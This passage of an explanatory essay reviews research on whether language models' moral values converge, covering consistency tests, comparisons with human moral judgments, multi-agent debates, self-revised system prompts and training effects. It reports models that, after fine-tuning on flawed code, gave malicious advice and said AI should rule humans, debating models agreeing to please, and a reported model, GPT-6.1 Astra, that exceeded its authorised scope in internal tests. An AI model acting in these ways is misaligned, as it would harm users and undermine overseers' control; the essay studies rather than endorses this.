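| Version of GPT-5.4 | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, which mildly supports the view that reflection makes values more consistent. But the pass rate of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

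A model fails the test if its chance of choosing the park drops even from 0.50 to 0.48 at a single step, but it passes if it chooses the park every time, however good or bad the park is. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but was the least likely of the 16 models to show a reliable upward trend as the outcomes improved. Some of its success may therefore reflect indifference to the improvements rather than coherence.

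Ajayi and colleagues did not measure whether models agree with one another, so the reported similarity may still be real. But a model with inconsistent preferences has no definite utility function for another model's to converge with. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest the models reproduce contradictions in their training texts, since people disagree more about religion than about whether to save lives.

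### Closer to people or further from them?

Some studies compare models with people rather than with one another. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everybody. For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto gave thousands of similar dilemmas to 75 language model configurations. He calculated how strongly each model's choices depended on nine factors, including the victims' ages, how many there were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. He then measured the distance D between each model's nine figures and the human averages.

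Larger models were closer to people. If S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, the relationship was roughly:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model's distance from the human averages is proportional to its number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. A model with ten times as many parameters is therefore about 21% closer to those averages, and a thousandfold increase would only halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

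In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared the moral judgments of 21 models with those of a representative sample of Americans. He asked the models to rate 116 examples of bad behaviour, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's terrible year, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For almost every developer, the more capable models' ratings were further from the Americans' ratings. These models treated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious, and cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as more serious.

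Both results can be true because the two researchers asked about different things and compared the models with different people. The Moral Machine doesn't ask about loyalty to an employer, so a model could agree with most people that a car should spare the larger group but disagree with them about that loyalty. Takemoto's human averages came from volunteers in many countries, while Kirgis compared the models only with Americans.

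Models can move further from people's values while moving closer to each other's. Suppose we score everybody on how much they value loyalty, with the average American at 0. Two older models score −1 and +1, and two newer ones score −3 and −3.5. The newer models are further from the average American, but they are only 0.5 apart, while the older ones are 2 apart. Moving closer to people does limit how far apart models can be, since two models that are each within 0.3 of the human average can't be more than 0.6 apart. Takemoto's result therefore gives some support to convergence between large models, but only on his nine factors.

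Kirgis also writes that models differ more from one another as they become more capable, but his evidence for this is weaker than his evidence that they move away from Americans' values. It mainly shows that models from the same developer resemble one another and that the more capable ones have moved in the same general direction. That would be compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found. Takemoto leaves open whether large models are approaching one set of values or just becoming more consistent.

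### Is there a shared core?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, scoring models and people on ten kinds of value, including power, tradition and self-direction. It concludes that advanced models share a narrow, idealised set of values that no human population holds. On its measure, most models are further from even the nearest country than the two most different countries are from each other (a distance of 0.484).

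The evidence that models differ from people is better than the evidence that models resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the models' tight cluster with a map that reduces ten dimensions to two, which can make groups look more compact than they are. On a single scale of distance, their commercial models range from 0.54 for Doubao 1.5 to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with a tight cluster. They also report that about half of the models they examined closely gave less varied answers than any national population, but one model answering repeatedly would be expected to vary less than a whole country.

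In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Each offered two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favoured options that stood for exploration and personal growth over those that stood for kindness and connection with others.

This need not conflict with Kirgis's finding that models rated uncaring behaviour as more wrong than Americans did, because a model can rate laughing at an amputee as very wrong and still advise somebody to leave their friends for a better job. "Caring" in one questionnaire may have little to do with "caring" in another, so agreement between models on either one is weak evidence about their values in general. Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between the same options, so we can't tell whether the models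 valued personal growth more than people do.

### Models that argue with one another

If good arguments lead minds to agree, models that exchange arguments should end up agreeing for reasons that don't depend on who speaks first. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked pairs of models to decide who was to blame in 1,000 disputed stories from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. If the models disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

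Most debates ended in agreement, but GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. GPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed about 464 of the 1,000 stories. Gemini then changed its verdict on 412 of them, and GPT on only 6. GPT and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about 339 stories, and Claude changed its verdict on 282 of them, while GPT did so on 31. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, each changed its verdict on about a third of the 1,000 stories.

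Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran debates in which the models took turns, so that the second speaker saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude went first, GPT agreed with it in the opening round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT went first, Claude agreed only about 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. GPT seldom changed a verdict it had already given, but it readily adopted one it had just read. Better arguments from GPT can't explain this difference, because the same two models were arguing about the same stories.

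When Sachdeva and van Nuenen also asked the models to treat reaching agreement as just as important as being right, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. In the debates that ended in agreement, the values the models cited overlapped 30% to 60% more at the end than at the start. This looks like convergence on values as well as verdicts, though a model that changes its verdict may just be repeating the other model's reasons. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with models that are now old.

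*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) suggests that argument influences models most where they are unsure. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, debate raised the rate of unanimous answers by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs, but made almost no difference on clear moral norms, where the debaters already agreed. About three quarters of the changes on moral trade-offs were already fixed when a debater had read the others' messages but not yet written any reasoning of its own. This could be conformity, but it could also be persuasion, since people sometimes change their minds as soon as they read a good argument.

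A change of mind during a debate may not result from the debate. Researchers compared the answers that debating models wrote with private answers read out of the models. On some moral and political questions, the private answers changed less often during a debate than when the models had no contact, by up to 19 points. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) lists further reasons for caution: models may agree in order to please, weaker models may give way to more assertive ones, and similar models may settle on whatever most of them thought at the start.

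### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Letting a model reflect without an opponent might be a fairer test. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model usually reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and let them write, test and revise their own. He gave them no goal in a third of the 54 runs and asked them to make themselves happier or better in the rest.

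Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value, even when it was free to choose any goal. One Claude model gradually cut its instructions down to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

The shared values were already there in the first draft, so the models did not reach them by revising. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them write any instructions. Each model's final drafts were closer to its own original answers than to any other model's answers. The models seem to have been describing values they already had from training.

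The descriptions may also have had little effect on GPT-4o's answers. Stroganov regenerated the answers from before and after 20 of its revisions and had GPT-4o judge each pair without telling it which was which. It could not reliably prefer either answer in any of the 20 comparisons. One run produced 101 versions, all of which still used the vocabulary of the shared values. Stroganov acknowledges that he measured the content of the prompts, not how a model would behave if honesty had a downside.

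### How training changes a model's values

Retraining experiments provide more direct evidence about causes. In experiments reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models a little further training on computer code with hidden security flaws. Some of these models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should rule over humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class.

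Training these models on a narrow task changed their apparent values across many subjects, though nobody had given them an argument for cruelty. Perhaps the examples made a model more likely to write as the kind of character who secretly sabotages people's work, and such a character has other bad qualities too.

Training can also move a model's values in a direction people choose. Mazeika and colleagues built a simulated citizens' assembly from American census data and retrained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, including on questions the training had not covered.

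Even a change of instructions can greatly alter a model's answers. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a model how robots should act in situations from science fiction and compared its answers with human votes. The model agreed with people 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when its prompt included a written list of ethical rules. With a prompt designed to make it misbehave, agreement fell to 23.3%, and adding the rules raised it to 92.3%. In one question, the model played an AI that could turn everything, including people, into paperclips. With the rules in its prompt, it approved of stopping to ask its creators for guidance, as the human voters did. The same trained model can therefore seem decent or dangerous depending on its prompt, which makes it hard to say which answers reveal its values.

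These experiments show that training is enough to change a model's apparent values, but not that argument can't change them. Language models learn from texts that contain many moral arguments, which presumably influence what the models say. But the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, whether or not the reasoning in that text is good. A bad argument that appears often could therefore influence a model more than a good one that rarely appears.

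### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models they studied became more alike because they learned from much of the same data. Developers also give their models similar further training, using human ratings or written principles to make them helpful and harmless, and often train small models to imitate larger ones. Because of these shared influences, agreement among many models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent minds would be.

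Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence such agreement provides. If n witnesses are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent witnesses. Nobody knows r for language models, but if it were 0.8, the 23 models in *Utility Engineering* would provide as much evidence as 23 ÷ (1 + 22 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent witnesses.

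Human writing may contain moral knowledge, as a moral realist could reply, and models trained on it may therefore learn moral truths. But the evidence for those truths would be in the human writing, and finding the same opinions in a model trained on it would add very little.

Disagreement between models is also weak evidence against convergence. Developers sometimes want their models to have different personalities, and today's models may not yet reason well enough about ethics to find the right answers, if there are any.

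To test convergence properly, researchers would need models that had not learned their values from the same people. No model in these studies was trained without human moral text, and it would be very hard to produce one, because novels, laws, news reports and jokes are full of moral judgements. Researchers could more practically train several models on texts from societies with sharply different moral codes, real or invented. They would then have the models exchange arguments, varying which model spoke first and replacing some good arguments with bad ones of the same length. If the models moved towards the same values whatever the order, and only when the arguments were good, that would be much better evidence of convergence than any study has produced so far. Researchers would also have to check what the models did when acting on those values meant giving something up, since all of these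 studies relied mainly on what models said or chose in a test.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

The behaviour of a company's most advanced model may seem more informative than any questionnaire. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised in internal tests.

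If the report is right, it is evidence against the view that a capable enough machine will behave well without further effort. The orthogonality thesis allows this sort of combination of ability and bad behaviour. But the report is little evidence of what the model ultimately valued. A model might exceed its authority because it is trying too hard to finish a task it was given, much as an eager employee might borrow a colleague's password.

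The case also has no comparison group. We would need results on the same tests from less capable models with the same training and from an equally capable model with different training. Models that fail dramatically are also more likely to reach the newspapers than models that pass. A believer in convergence can say that GPT-6.1 Astra was not yet intelligent enough to see why it should respect the limits, and a sceptic could have dismissed a perfect record by saying that OpenAI had trained it to pass.
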